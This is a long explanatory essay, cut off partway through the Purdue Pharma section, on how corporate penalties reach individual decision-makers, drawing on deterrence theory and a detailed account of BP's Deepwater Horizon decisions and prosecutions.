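# Large corporate penalties and the people who made the decisions: Boeing, Volkswagen, Purdue Pharma, BP and the lessons for AI developers

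## How is a fine on a company supposed to change what one person decides?

A company-level penalty is a fine, forfeiture, settlement or damages award that a company owes and that no person in it has to pay. Four companies have owed some of the largest on record: BP, for the 2010 explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and the resulting oil spill; Purdue Pharma, for how it marketed the opioid painkiller OxyContin; Volkswagen, for software that cheated emissions tests on its diesel cars; and Boeing, after two fatal crashes of its 737 MAX airliner. At each company, particular people made the risky choices, approved them or could have stopped them. This section calls those people decision-makers, whatever their rank. A penalty reaches a decision-maker if that person loses money, pay or liberty because of it.

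Each case raises two questions, whether any decision-maker faced personal consequences and whether the company's later decisions changed. The answers can differ. A company might rebuild its safety department without anyone losing pay, or an executive might go to jail while their old employer carries on as before. Critics often say that the big fines failed, which is a claim about later decisions and can't be settled by showing that no executive was punished. The same two questions apply to companies that build AI, whose staff decide how much time and money to spend, and how much delay to accept, for the sake of safety.

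### How a company becomes guilty

A company has no mind, so it cannot itself intend a crime. American federal law, which matters most here because all four companies faced US authorities, deals with this by treating an employee's act as the employer's, a doctrine called *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). Under the US Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, the guidance for federal prosecutors, the government has to show that the employee acted within the scope of the job and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company.

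Neither requirement is hard to meet. A company can be liable even if it made no money from the act or had a rule against it. In a 1985 case, Automated Medical Laboratories argued that the employee at fault had acted out of personal ambition. The appeals court upheld the company's conviction, reasoning that his advancement depended on the company doing well. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, the law professors Arlen and Kraakman (1997) note that the doctrine covers civil wrongs as well as crimes, and extends to the acts of salesmen, clerical workers and truck drivers. The people who commit the crime ordinarily face prosecution alongside the company, according to *Corporate Criminal Liability*, the Congressional Research Service's overview of the federal law.

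A criminal case against a company can end in several ways. If the company pleads guilty, it admits the crime in court and is convicted. The judge can then impose a fine, paid to the state as punishment, and order payments to victims. Government agencies may also bar a convicted company from public contracts. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge and drop it later if the company keeps agreed terms. Under a non-prosecution agreement, they agree not to pursue a charge on the same condition. *Soft on Corporate Crime*, in which the campaign group Public Citizen attacks such deals, describes them as usually including a fine, promised reforms and sometimes a monitor, and ending the matter after two or three years. The Department of Justice argues for these agreements in its guidance on the ground that a conviction can badly hurt employees, pensioners and customers who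 had no part in the crime.

An outside monitor is an independent person or firm that checks, for a set period, whether the company is making the changes it promised. Under the guidance, prosecutors should not use monitors as a punishment. Prosecutors can also decline to bring charges. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* lists 74 public criminal outcomes of these kinds for 2025, including declinations. That number is close to those of earlier years, but the sums recovered were lower.

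In a civil settlement, a company pays to end a lawsuit or a regulator's case without a criminal conviction. Anyone who counts only criminal fines will miss much of what companies pay. The French bank BNP Paribas's $8.9 billion penalty for breaching US sanctions consisted of a $4 billion criminal fine and nearly $5 billion in civil payments, according to the law professor John Coffee's *Crime and the Corporation* (2022). Coffee also cites a study by the legal scholar Brandon Garrett of 255 corporate criminal cases from 2001 to 2012, in which 47% of the companies paid no criminal fine.

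Penalizing a company is not supposed to shield individuals. Under current Department of Justice guidance, prosecuting a company "is not a substitute" for prosecuting guilty people, and no deal with a company should protect anyone in it from criminal liability except in extraordinary circumstances.

### The path from the company's money to the employee's choice

Even if prosecutors charge no individuals and only the company pays, the theory still predicts a change in behaviour. The fine makes the company's owners poorer, so they complain to the board of directors. The board then changes how the company pays people, how closely it supervises them and whom it dismisses. Employees notice these changes and take more care.

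A good argument for fining the company is that it knows far more than a court about where its risks lie and how to reduce them cheaply. Arlen and Kraakman list some of the measures a company can use, such as strict accounting for chemical waste, outside lawyers who review disclosure documents, recordings of brokers' telephone calls, and pay tied to long-run profit. Tying pay to long-run profit matters because the eventual penalty reduces that profit but usually doesn't reduce this year's. A regulator would struggle to dictate all these measures, since a bonus scheme that rewards good work also tends to reward profitable cheating, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside. It is simpler to charge the company for the harm and let it find the best way to avoid the penalty.

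Each link can fail, however. The owners, for example, have the power to replace the board but little reason to use it. Coffee reports that institutions such as pension and mutual funds hold over 70% of the shares of large American public companies, and the three biggest asset managers alone hold over 23%. Under the law of Delaware, which governs most large American corporations, holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove the whole board by signing a document. But State Street, one of the three, holds around 10,000 different stocks, so a fine on one company has little effect on the value of its portfolio.

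The fines have also been small relative to the companies' value. Coffee cites Garrett's figures for 2001 to 2012, in which the average fine on a public company was 0.04% of its market value. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, fined Facebook $5 billion, by far its largest penalty until then, and Facebook's shares rose 1.8% that day. Coffee warns against reading too much into such reactions. Share prices often fall earlier, when news of the wrongdoing first breaks, and the damage to a company's reputation can exceed the fine. The lack of a fall on the day of the settlement is therefore weak evidence that the whole affair cost the owners nothing, though it does suggest that they had already allowed for most of what the settlement contained.

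### Why losing a wage may not be enough

Even if the owners care and the board acts, the last link can still fail, as Polinsky and Shavell (1993) showed in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*. Their worked example needs only simple arithmetic.

An employee does a job in which an accident would cause $500,000 of harm to outsiders. The chance of an accident is 4% if she is careless and 1% if she takes care, which costs her $2,000 in time and effort. The average harm is therefore $20,000 (4% of $500,000) without care and $5,000 with it. Taking care is worthwhile for society because it prevents $15,000 of harm for $2,000.

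The law makes the company pay the full $500,000 after any accident, whether or not anyone was careless. Lawyers call this strict liability. The company would much prefer a careful employee, but it cannot observe how careful she is, and the worst it can do to her after an accident is to withhold her entire wage. To take the job at all she must come out with $30,000 on average, after the cost of care. If *w* is the wage she receives when no accident happens, a careful employee needs:

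0.99*w* − $2,000 = $30,000, so *w* = $32,323

With that contract in hand, she considers not bothering. She saves the $2,000, and her chance of keeping the wage drops from 99% to 96%:

0.96 × $32,323 = $31,030

She is careless because it leaves her $1,030 better off. Care costs her $2,000 and raises her chance of keeping her $32,323 wage by three percentage points, which is worth about $970 to her. She would have to stand to lose almost $66,700 for care to leave her better off. The company's half-million-dollar bill is not part of her calculation.

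Now let the state fine her $100,000 after an accident, on top of the lost wage. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can get at money the company cannot, because a person who may go to jail for not paying will use up her savings and borrow from relatives. She wants a slightly higher wage to make up for the risk:

0.99*w* − (0.01 × $100,000) − $2,000 = $30,000, so *w* = $33,333

If she is careless under this contract, her average return is:

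(0.96 × $33,333) − (0.04 × $100,000) = $28,000

| | Company can only withhold the wage | State can also fine her $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wage if no accident happens | $32,323 | $33,333 |
| Her average return with care | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Her average return without care | $31,030 | $28,000 |
| What she does | Takes no care | Takes care |

The fine is a fifth of the harm, which is still more than the example needs, because anything above $34,000 would change her choice here. She will choose to take care if the sum she stands to lose, multiplied by how much care lowers the probability of losing it, exceeds what care costs her.

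Polinsky and Shavell then conclude that once the employee faces a fine of her own, the company should owe the harm minus her fine, or $400,000 instead of $500,000. The company already pays for her fine indirectly, because her higher wage includes $1,000 to compensate her for the risk of it (1% of $100,000). If the company also owed the full $500,000, its average cost would be $33,000 in wages plus $5,000 in liability, or $38,000. Her work costs society only $37,000: $30,000 for her labour, $2,000 for care and $5,000 for the harm that still occurs. Lowering the company's liability to $400,000 removes the extra $1,000, so the price of the product reflects its true cost to society.

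The company also gains from the arrangement. Without the personal fine, it employs a careless worker and pays $50,000 on average, with $30,000 going to wages and $20,000 to liability. With the fine, it pays $38,000, or $37,000 after the reduction. An employer who understood the example would welcome personal fines on its own staff, although companies don't usually talk about them that way.

The reduction makes sense for accidents, such as one during drilling, but much less for deliberate wrongs, such as a scheme to defeat emissions tests. Arlen and Kraakman point out that a company has no reason to raise wages to cover an employee's risk of punishment for an intentional offence that the company does not want and the employee can simply avoid. No reduction is then needed, and the company should face the full cost.

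Polinsky and Shavell say that a bigger fine on the company generally would not change the employee's choice, because a company that already bears the whole harm is already putting as much pressure on its employee as it can. They add that if the company may escape detection, the fine should rise to the harm divided by the chance of being held liable. They also allow that a large enough fine might lead the company to pay an "efficiency wage", a wage so generous that the employee is afraid to lose it. In the example that wage would be about $66,700, and the company would find it worth paying only if an accident cost it more than $1.2 million, nearly two and a half times the harm. A heavier penalty on the company can therefore change the employee's choice, but it is an expensive way to do so, and customers would pay far more for the product than it costs society to make.

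Polinsky and Shavell prefer a design that punishes the employee only if she was careless and charges the company whether or not anyone was. A careful employee then has nothing to fear and needs no extra pay, so the company again owes the full amount of the harm. This design requires courts that can tell whether an employee was careful. Where courts often get it wrong, people become too cautious or avoid useful work, which Polinsky and Shavell count against personal sanctions.

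The example is simpler than a real company because one person's care determines the risk, and everyone knows afterwards who that person was. An employee on a team may reasonably expect that nobody will ever identify her as the one at fault. Polinsky and Shavell rightly treat this as a reason why internal discipline falls even further short, but prosecutors face the same difficulty. The fine must also stay with the person who incurs it, and a company's promise to cover its staff's legal liabilities (indemnification), or insurance for directors and officers, can shift it elsewhere.

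### The deterrence trap

The discussion so far has assumed that the company can pay the fine. Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, asked what happens when it cannot. On the usual economic account, a company weighs what it would gain from an offence against the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection and conviction. If the gain is $1 million and the chance is 25%, the penalty has to reach $4 million before the offence stops being worthwhile.

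Suppose a company has $10 million in total wealth and could gain $1 million from an offence with an 8% chance of detection. To deter the offence, the fine would have to be $12.5 million ($1 million divided by 0.08). But the company can lose only the $10 million it has, so threatening it with a larger fine adds no deterrence. Coffee called this the deterrence trap. For this company, no fine can deter a million-dollar offence once the chance of detection falls below 10%. Unlike a company, an individual in the same position can still be sent to prison.

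Coffee thought low detection rates were common because victims of corporate offences often do not know they are victims. A shopper may never learn that they overpaid because of a price-fixing cartel, or that a product they used was carcinogenic.

The trap probably does not constrain fines on giant companies. If the average fine on a public company was 0.04% of market value, a fine a thousand times larger would still have taken only 40% of the company, so something other than the company's wealth was keeping fines low. Coffee suggested that judges hold back because they see that a ruinous fine would hurt workers, creditors and customers. His remedy was to collect very large fines in newly issued shares, which would put the cost on shareholders without draining the cash a company needs for wages and investment. In its strict form, the trap is mainly a problem for companies that could do harm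 out of proportion to what they own.

### The manager's own odds

Coffee's other argument applies even when there is enough money to pay the fine. In a large company, he wrote, headquarters sets financial targets and leaves the methods to the divisions. If headquarters orders a 15% increase in profits, for example, a middle manager has to find a way to deliver it, knowing that someone else is ready to take the job.

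Suppose an offence carries a 40% risk that the authorities will catch the company, which is probably far too high for the company to accept. But the manager believes that he will miss his target if he obeys the law, and that missing it carries a 50% chance of dismissal. Coffee concludes that crime "may well be attractive" to the manager even when it is a very bad risk for his employer.

The comparison leaves out too much to support that conclusion. It sets two probabilities side by side without accounting for how bad each outcome would be for the manager, even though dismissal and a criminal record are not equally bad. The 40% is also the company's risk of being caught, not the manager's risk of being punished. If the company is caught, he might escape punishment, or he might lose his job and then face trial. The comparison also leaves out timing. The target is due this quarter, but an investigation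 may take years.

A few pages later, Coffee gives a version that fixes part of this problem. A manager can secure a foreign arms sale with a bribe. He regards a conviction as three times as bad as dismissal, and he puts his chance of conviction at 25% and his chance of losing his position without the sale at 75%. Three times 25% is 75%, so the two threats are equal, and a small change in either would decide whether he pays the bribe.

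In the earlier case, if conviction is again three times as bad as dismissal, a 50% risk of dismissal outweighs any risk of personal conviction below one in six. Since the authorities catch the company 40% of the time, they would have to convict the manager in a little over two in five of those cases to make the crime the worse choice for him. Dismissal after the scandal would lower that figure somewhat. The size of the company's fine does not affect this calculation unless the company passes the cost on to him.

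As Coffee recognized, people do not make decisions with quite this much arithmetic. Nobody knows the true odds of detection. In role-playing experiments Coffee cites, businessmen took riskier decisions in small groups than alone, perhaps because groups are more optimistic about overcoming difficulties. Engineers may also suppress bad safety results out of loyalty to a project. In one case Coffee describes, a chemical plant put mercury into the Niagara River, apparently because its manager feared that the cost of complying would lead the company to close the already obsolete site. A larger fine on the company might only make a manager who is protecting his plant and its workers hide violations better.

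Coffee admitted that his portrait was "deliberately overdrawn" and called it a picture of the pathological organisation. Some companies let middle managers help set their own targets, and most accept some excuses for missing one. His point still holds, because even a healthy company can have a division where a risk is worth taking for the manager but not for the company.

In 1981 Coffee attributed most corporate crime to lower and middle managers. By 2022 he was more worried about the people above them, whom he called the least deterred group in the company. In his example, a junior manager pays bribes abroad. Senior managers have some idea of what is going on but never authorised or encouraged it. Prosecutors are unlikely to convict them of anything, and they have every reason not to ask questions while the profits continue. The two views are largely compatible, because senior managers create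 the pressure that leads junior managers to commit the crimes prosecutors can prove.

### Why a company may prefer not to look

Arlen and Kraakman showed that a board that takes the threat of fines seriously may rationally prefer not to know what its staff are doing. Looking for wrongdoing deters some of it, which saves the company money. But it also makes the remaining wrongdoing more likely to come to light, because it creates records that the government can demand and witnesses who may talk.

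In their example, five employees break the rules if the company does no monitoring, and the authorities detect each offence with a probability of one in five, so the company can expect to pay one fine. If it monitors properly, only three employees offend, but the chance of detecting each offence rises to one in two, so the company can expect to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of the monitoring. Monitoring prevents two of the five offences but leaves the company worse off. Raising the fine does not help, because the company would still expect to pay 50% more in fines if it monitored than if it did not.

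The result depends on the numbers. If monitoring cut the offences to two and raised the chance of detection only to one in three, the company could expect to pay two thirds of a fine, and it would have some reason to monitor. Even then, it would save less than everyone else gained, so it would tend to monitor too little.

Arlen and Kraakman propose making the penalty depend on what the company did to find and report the wrongdoing. Suppose a company that fails to monitor properly can expect a fine of twice the cost of monitoring, while one that monitors properly owes no fine. Monitoring then costs the company half as much as failing to monitor. In their proposal, however, a company that monitors and reports should still owe the harm divided by the chance of detection, so that it also pays for offences nobody discovers, and a company that does not should owe more.

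American practice has moved in this direction. In March 2026 the Department of Justice released its first corporate enforcement policy for all its criminal cases, saying it aimed to encourage companies to come forward. As Debevoise & Plimpton's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) explains, companies that report themselves may avoid charges, and prosecutors will not require a monitor if the company also cooperates fully. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Department-Wide Message to the White Collar Bar* (2026) gives the terms for "near miss" companies, which cooperate but report late or have aggravating factors. They normally get a non-prosecution agreement of under three years, no monitor, and 50% to 75% off the low end of the fine range in the federal sentencing guidelines. Even a company that escapes charges must give up its gains and compensate victims. That may still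 be less than Arlen and Kraakman would make it pay, because it covers only the wrongs that have come to light.

Coffee is sceptical of this kind of leniency. Writing before the new policy, he observed that companies rarely reported themselves despite the legal incentives, and that courts gave generous credit for compliance programmes that had plainly not worked. He cites Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, who studied the internal records of several large multinationals and estimated that each recorded at least two instances of misconduct a week, far more than public enforcement data suggest. Coffee concedes that one study cannot produce a reliable estimate. If the estimate is even roughly right, though, these companies were still looking for misconduct and finding it, but mostly not reporting it, so the incentive to report may matter more than the incentive to search.

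### When a company can discipline its own staff

Coffee sets out a reply to most of this from Chicago School economists and lawyers, including the judge and scholar Richard Posner. They argued that if the penalty on a company is high enough, the company will deal with its own wrongdoers, and will do so better than the state can. It already supervises them, and it can usually dismiss someone on suspicion alone, without proving anything beyond reasonable doubt. Posner added that dismissal hurts because people who lose their jobs for misconduct cannot easily find equivalent ones.

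Polinsky and Shavell prove that if a company can take enough money from an employee, making the company liable for the harm is sufficient and the state need not punish her. The amount is modest in their example, where the employee would have taken care without any public fine if the company had been able to collect $34,000 from her savings after an accident. The company must be able to collect much more when an employee chooses how much care to take, rather than simply whether to take care, because she then has to weigh every small saving of effort against nearly the whole harm. For an accident that would do $1 million of damage, they calculate that the company would need to be able to collect $939,000.

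The reply therefore holds under fairly specific conditions. The company must expect to lose by the offence, which excludes cases of the deterrence trap. It must be able to work out who was responsible, and investigating must not cost it more than it saves. The people responsible must have a good deal that the company can take away, such as deferred bonuses or shares they cannot sell for years, and they must still be within reach when the truth emerges. A bank whose traders have large deferred bonuses and recorded telephone lines comes close to meeting these conditions, but a project on which forty engineers each approved a small part over six years, and half of them now work elsewhere, does not. Arlen and Kraakman add that the threat of dismissal does little to deter a manager who breaks the rules to save his job, because he expects to be dismissed if he follows them.

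The reply is weakest for senior executives, because the people who would have to impose the discipline may have made the decision themselves or preferred not to hear about it. Coffee found in 1981 that evidence of internal discipline was "conspicuously absent" among senior executives. In the cases he had seen, companies dismissed a convicted executive only if he went to prison, and rarely even then. Those cases date from the 1970s. Federal prosecutors deciding whether to charge a company now consider whether it has disciplined its wrongdoers, including through their pay. This gives a board a reason to act even if shareholders are inattentive.

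How well punishing individuals works is an empirical question, and Coffee saw a danger in relying on it alone without also penalizing the company. A very large company can easily replace a middle manager. If the manager is the only one punished, his superiors can give his successor the same targets.

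## Whom did the Deepwater Horizon penalties reach at BP?

When the Deepwater Horizon exploded on 20 April 2010, killing eleven men, BP was still subject to criminal penalties for two earlier accidents. In March 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery had killed 15 contract workers and injured more than 170 people. A year later a corroded pipeline at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska leaked about 200,000 gallons of oil. In October 2007 BP agreed to plead guilty over both, with a $50 million fine for Texas City and $20 million in fines and other payments for Alaska. The Department of Justice's *British Petroleum to Pay More Than $370 Million in Environmental Crimes, Fraud* (2007) also announced a third case, in which BP paid about $303 million for cornering the market in propane. Prosecutors charged four former traders in the propane case, but a judge later dismissed the charges. Prosecutors announced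 no charges against individuals over the explosion or the leak.

Several obligations from these cases still bound BP in April 2010. In *U.S. v. BP Products North America Inc* (2009), Judge Lee Rosenthal approved the Texas City plea on 12 March 2009, starting three years of probation. The conditions included studying the refinery's relief valves and overhauling its flares, at an estimated cost of $265 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Prosecution of Environmental Crimes by the Environment and Natural Resources Division* (2007). The Alaskan subsidiary had begun three years of probation in November 2007, which could be shortened if it replaced pipelines and improved leak detection. A three-year deferred prosecution agreement in the propane case, with an outside monitor, ran until October 2010.

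These penalties had not fixed the problem at Texas City. In November 2009 safety regulators proposed a record $87.4 million fine because BP had left hazards at the refinery uncorrected since the explosion, according to Insurance Journal's *BP Products to Pay $50M for Illegal Emissions at Texas City Refinery* (2011). BP later paid $50.6 million of it and promised to spend at least $500 million on safety there, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *BP to Pay $50.6 Million Fine for Failures at Refinery* (2010). In the six weeks from 6 April 2010, a period that includes the blowout, the refinery illegally released about 500,000 pounds of air pollutants.

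The earlier penalties are weaker evidence about drilling because they fell on other subsidiaries, and the conditions the Department of Justice described concerned valves, flares and pipelines. An engineer planning a well in the Gulf of Mexico could ignore those conditions without violating BP's probation.

### The choices at the Macondo well

The Deepwater Horizon rig was finishing Macondo, an exploratory well about 50 miles off Louisiana in 5,000 feet of water. Oil and gas that far down are under great pressure. While drilling, a crew holds them back with a heavy fluid called mud. Before the rig can leave, the crew has to replace the mud with other barriers, chiefly cement at the bottom of the well. BP's engineers in Houston designed the well and specified the work. The contractor Transocean supplied the rig and its crew, and Halliburton supplied the cement. Two BP supervisors on the rig,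 called well site leaders, directed the contractors.

By 9 April the well was $60 million over budget and 54 days late, and each further day cost BP about $1 million. Judge Carl Barbier gave these figures in *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014), after a non-jury civil trial in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana. The rig also had to move to two other wells, one of which BP had to start by 16 May or risk losing the lease.

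| Choice | Who made it | What it saved | Did the court find that it helped cause the blowout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill a last 100 feet through fragile rock | BP | No figure, but the court called profit the motive | Yes |
| Line the well with one long casing instead of a shorter liner | BP engineers on shore | Some initial cost | No, and the choice was reasonable |
| Use 6 centralizers instead of 21 | John Guide, BP's wells team leader on shore | About 10 hours | No |
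| Pump the cement without a successful stability test | BP and Halliburton on shore | The wait for results | No |
| Skip a survey of the finished cement | Guide, on shore | 10 to 12 hours and up to about $530,000 | Yes |
| Separate mud from seawater with leftover fluid | BP on shore | The cost of disposal and of fresh fluid | Yes |
| Accept a failed pressure test | BP's well site leaders, with Transocean's crew, on the rig | The time for more tests and repairs | Yes |

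After the spill, President Obama set up the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. In *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, the Commission made a similar list, of nine decisions that each had a less risky alternative. People on shore made seven of them and people on the rig made two. Seven of the nine saved time, and the Commission could not tell whether the other two did. It also could not say whether anyone had knowingly taken a greater risk to save money. Barbier, who had heard trial evidence, went further and called three of the choices "profit-driven": drilling the last 100 feet, skipping the survey and using the leftover fluid.

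The argument over centralizers shows why motive is hard to establish. Centralizers hold the casing, the steel pipe that lines a well, in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it. A Halliburton engineer's computer model predicted problems if BP used only six. While Guide was out of the office, a colleague got a senior manager's permission to fly 15 more to the rig. Guide objected the next day, both because they would take ten hours to install and because parts might come off and jam the casing on its way down. Brett Cocales, a BP engineer who thought centralizers were useful, gave in with the words "who cares, it's done, end of story". It seemed to the National Commission that the team had focused on one danger without weighing the others, which is a different failing from greed.

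The skipped survey, a cement bond log, is a clearer case. The log uses sound to show where the cement has gone, and technicians were already on the rig to run one. BP's plan called for it only if the well lost fluid during cementing, which had not happened. On the morning of 20 April, Guide asked on a conference call whether to run the log anyway, and nobody from BP, Halliburton or Transocean said yes. The District Court found that the log would have shown that the cement was in the wrong place in time for BP to repair it.

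The log would have cost BP about $1 million, including rig time. BP eventually set aside $55 billion for the disaster, so the log was worth running if it cut the chance of such a disaster by at least one in 55,000. The company therefore had ample financial reason to run it, and a larger fine would have added little. The people on the call either did not see the danger or stood to lose far less than the company did.

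### The misread test

Without the log, the only remaining check on the cement was a negative pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure inside the well and watches whether anything flows in. If the pressure builds up again, the well is leaking. That evening the pressure on the drill pipe rose three times, the last time to 1,400 pounds per square inch. BP's well site leaders, Donald Vidrine and Robert Kaluza, then had the crew watch a second pipe, the kill line, which showed no flow for 30 minutes. They declared the test a success although the pressure on the drill pipe was still 1,400 pounds per square inch. According to the District Court, the leftover fluid had probably clogged the kill line. The two men attributed the drill pipe pressure to a "bladder effect", but no witness at the trial had ever heard of that being used as grounds for passing such a test.

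At 8:52 p.m. Vidrine telephoned Mark Hafle, BP's senior drilling engineer in Houston, and mentioned the two readings. Hafle told him that a properly arranged test could not produce both. Vidrine answered that he was satisfied, and Hafle did not pursue the matter, although he could have viewed data from the well on his office computer. For about 36 minutes after the call ended, closing the well would still have prevented the disaster. Barbier found both men reckless. He also found that BP's internal investigators had known about the call, and inferred that they left it out of their published report to spare BP further blame.

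Vidrine and Kaluza had little support. The National Commission found that BP had no internal procedure for running or interpreting the test and had not formally trained its staff in it. The well site leaders first saw the day's plan at 10:43 a.m. Kaluza was on his first stint as a well site leader on the Deepwater Horizon, and BP had apparently not told him about many of the difficulties with the cement. Still, a test of this kind either passes or fails, and every expert at the trial, including BP's own, agreed that this one could not count as a pass.

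### What BP rewarded

BP judged its drilling staff partly on whether a well came in below its authorised budget, according to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement's *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011), as quoted in EHS Today's *Deepwater Horizon*. Employees testified that their evaluations also depended on how quickly they delivered the well. The federal investigators found "no comparable performance measure for occupational safety achievements".

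Even such a measure might have missed the danger, because a rig can go years without injuries while the risk of a blowout grows. Occupational safety means protecting workers from injury, while process safety means the procedures that keep a whole operation under control.

Some staff saw the effect of these incentives at the time. After the Macondo well took in unwanted fluid in March 2010, a BP geologist blamed the drilling team's "we can get away with this" attitude in an email that the District Court quotes. He doubted that the team would learn from it, given "the real push to make hole". This fits Coffee's picture of managers under pressure to meet a target, but it does not prove that any particular person at Macondo took a shortcut to get a better evaluation.

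### What the company paid

In November 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to 14 criminal charges, 11 of them for manslaughter, and to pay $4 billion. In 2015 it agreed to pay the federal government and five states $20.8 billion in a civil settlement, part of which was tax-deductible. Both amounts are in Bloomberg's *Deepwater Horizon Well Site Leader Pleads Guilty* (2015).

In its plea, BP admitted that its well site leaders had supervised the pressure test negligently and had not alerted engineers on shore during it. The passage Barbier quotes from the plea does not mention the skipped log or Hafle. Two years after the plea, Barbier spread the blame more widely, assigning 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton.

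The rank of the people at fault also affected what BP owed. Under the Clean Water Act, the main federal law on water pollution, a company faces higher penalties for the gross negligence of any employee, however junior. Barbier thought BP's conduct also deserved punitive damages, which are extra damages meant to punish. But the appeals court above him allowed those only if the recklessness came from company policy or from an official who set it, and neither Vidrine nor Hafle set policy. Barbier plainly disliked this result, observing that pressurised oil and gas presumably behave the same way whether an executive or a well site leader misreads the test.

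### The five people charged

Prosecutors charged four BP employees and one Halliburton manager. Only Kaluza and Vidrine faced charges over the blowout itself.

| Person | Charges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Kaluza, well site leader | 22 counts of manslaughter and one of water pollution | Manslaughter charges fell away; a jury acquitted him of pollution in February 2016 |
| Donald Vidrine, well site leader | The same | Manslaughter charges fell away; he pleaded guilty to the pollution misdemeanour and received 10 months' probation, with 100 hours of community service and $50,000 in restitution under his plea deal |
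| Kurt Mix, engineer | Obstruction of justice, for deleting text messages about the size of the spill | A jury convicted him, but the judge ordered a new trial; he then pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received six months' probation |
| David Rainey, vice president for exploration | Obstructing Congress and making false statements about the size of the spill | A judge dismissed the first charge and he won acquittal on the second |
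| Anthony Badalamenti, Halliburton manager | Destroying evidence after the spill | He pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received one year's probation |

Nobody went to prison. Insurance Journal noted when Kaluza won his case that no one in BP's onshore chain of command for the well had faced charges. Those not charged included Guide, who decided against the extra centralizers and the cement log, and Hafle, whom a federal judge had by then called reckless.

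The manslaughter cases failed for two reasons. The first involved half the counts, which came under an old seaman's manslaughter law that appealed to prosecutors because it requires only ordinary negligence. Judge Stanwood Duval ruled that the law did not cover well site leaders, who had no part in navigating the rig. Raymond reports in *Ex-BP Supervisors Win Dismissal of Some Manslaughter Charges* that nobody had applied the law to a drilling blowout in its 175 years, and that Duval would not extend it without clear signs that Congress wanted him to. An appeals court upheld his ruling in March 2015.

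The other 11 counts, for involuntary manslaughter, required prosecutors to prove a "wanton or reckless disregard" for human life. They dropped these counts in December 2015, and a spokesman said that witnesses had by then testified several times and "the factual landscape has changed". Barbier had found Vidrine reckless 15 months earlier, but the civil standard of proof, more likely than not, is lower than the criminal standard of beyond reasonable doubt. Vidrine and Kaluza had both declined to testify at the civil trial.

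The prosecutions over conduct after the explosion also ran into problems. ABA Journal's *Federal jury finds engineer not guilty in BP oil spill case* explains that the forewoman of Mix's jury had told the other jurors something about other BP cases that she overheard in a courthouse lift. Mix wrote that the three original prosecutors had withheld evidence in his favour and then left the case.

Lawyers for the accused called them scapegoats. Kaluza's lawyers told the jury that he was off duty when others made the final decisions, and that BP had sent him to a rig whose safety equipment did not work. The District Court supported the point about equipment, finding that an automatic shut-off would have sealed the well if Transocean had maintained it properly. The prosecutor argued that other people's negligence did not excuse Kaluza's. The jury acquitted him in less than two hours. David Uhlmann,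 a former head of the Department of Justice's environmental crimes section, defended the attempt to hold individuals responsible, but in the Associated Press' *Manslaughter Charges Dropped for BP Supervisors in Oil Spill* he blames senior managers for a culture that encouraged risk. Keith Jones, whose son Gordon died on the rig, regretted that no one would spend any time in prison.

The scapegoat argument is convincing as a complaint about who escaped charges, since most of the choices that raised the risk came from Houston and prosecutors charged none of the people who made them. It is a weaker defence of Vidrine, who got the right answer from Hafle and then ordered the crew to keep removing the mud. His $50,000 was one eighty-thousandth of what BP paid in its criminal case, and it appears to be the only money that a criminal court took from anyone at BP for a decision made before the explosion.

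### The chief executive, and what changed afterwards

Tony Hayward became chief executive in 2007, promising to improve BP's safety record. In July 2010 BP announced that he would leave that October. He received a year's salary, a little over £1 million, and kept a pension worth about £600,000 a year. He got no bonus for 2010, and his shares had lost much of their value. He lost his job and a good deal of money because of the disaster, but mostly through the board's decisions and the fall in BP's share price, years before any court penalized the company.

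BP made its main internal changes just as early. In autumn 2010 Hayward's successor, Bob Dudley, created a central safety division with the power to intervene in operations anywhere in the company. He chose Mark Bly to run it. Bly had led the internal investigation that left out Hafle's telephone call. Dudley also made safety the only criterion for staff bonuses in the last quarter of that year. Under its 2012 plea, BP also took on outside monitors for safety and ethics.

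BP reported that its most serious process safety incidents, such as large leaks and fires, fell from 74 in 2011 to 43 in 2012 and 20 in 2013. The number fell partly because the company shrank. BP sold the Texas City refinery to Marathon Petroleum in early 2013 and had been selling oilfields since 2010 to pay for the spill. The refinery sale can't explain the drop in 2012, though, so some of the improvement was probably real.

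It is harder to credit the penalties with these changes, because the new division and the bonus rule came two years before the plea and five years before the civil settlement. BP's leaders certainly expected heavy penalties in 2010, which may have influenced them. But they also faced clean-up costs, claims from thousands of businesses, a collapsed share price and the threat of losing access to the Gulf of Mexico. The plea and the settlement together were less than half of the $55 billion that BP set aside. After Texas City, BP had also paid victims about $1.6 billion on top of its fine, according to International Business Times' *BP to pay $373 million in fines in U.S. cases*, and regulators still found hazards there that it had not fixed. The bonus rule at least put drilling staff's own bonuses at risk, which none of the penalties before 2010 had done.

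## Why did Purdue Pharma offend again after three executives were convicted?

Purdue Pharma is a better test than BP of whether convicting senior people works, because prosecutors convicted three Purdue executives and no one senior at BP. In May 2007 the president of a Purdue company, its chief lawyer and its former head of medical affairs pleaded guilty to a crime over the marketing of OxyContin. In November 2020 Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty to three federal felonies and admitted that the first of them began in about May 2007, the same month the executives pleaded guilty.

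### The 2007 convictions

OxyContin is a slow-release tablet of oxycodone, an opioid one and a half times as strong as morphine. From the mid-1990s until June 2001, Purdue's supervisors and sales staff marketed it as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers. *The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc. and Top Executives Plead Guilty to Misbranding* (US Attorney's Office, Western District of Virginia, 2007) states that they had no medical research to support this. They also told some doctors that the oxycodone was hard to extract for injection, although Purdue's own study had found that an abuser could extract about 68% of it from a crushed tablet.

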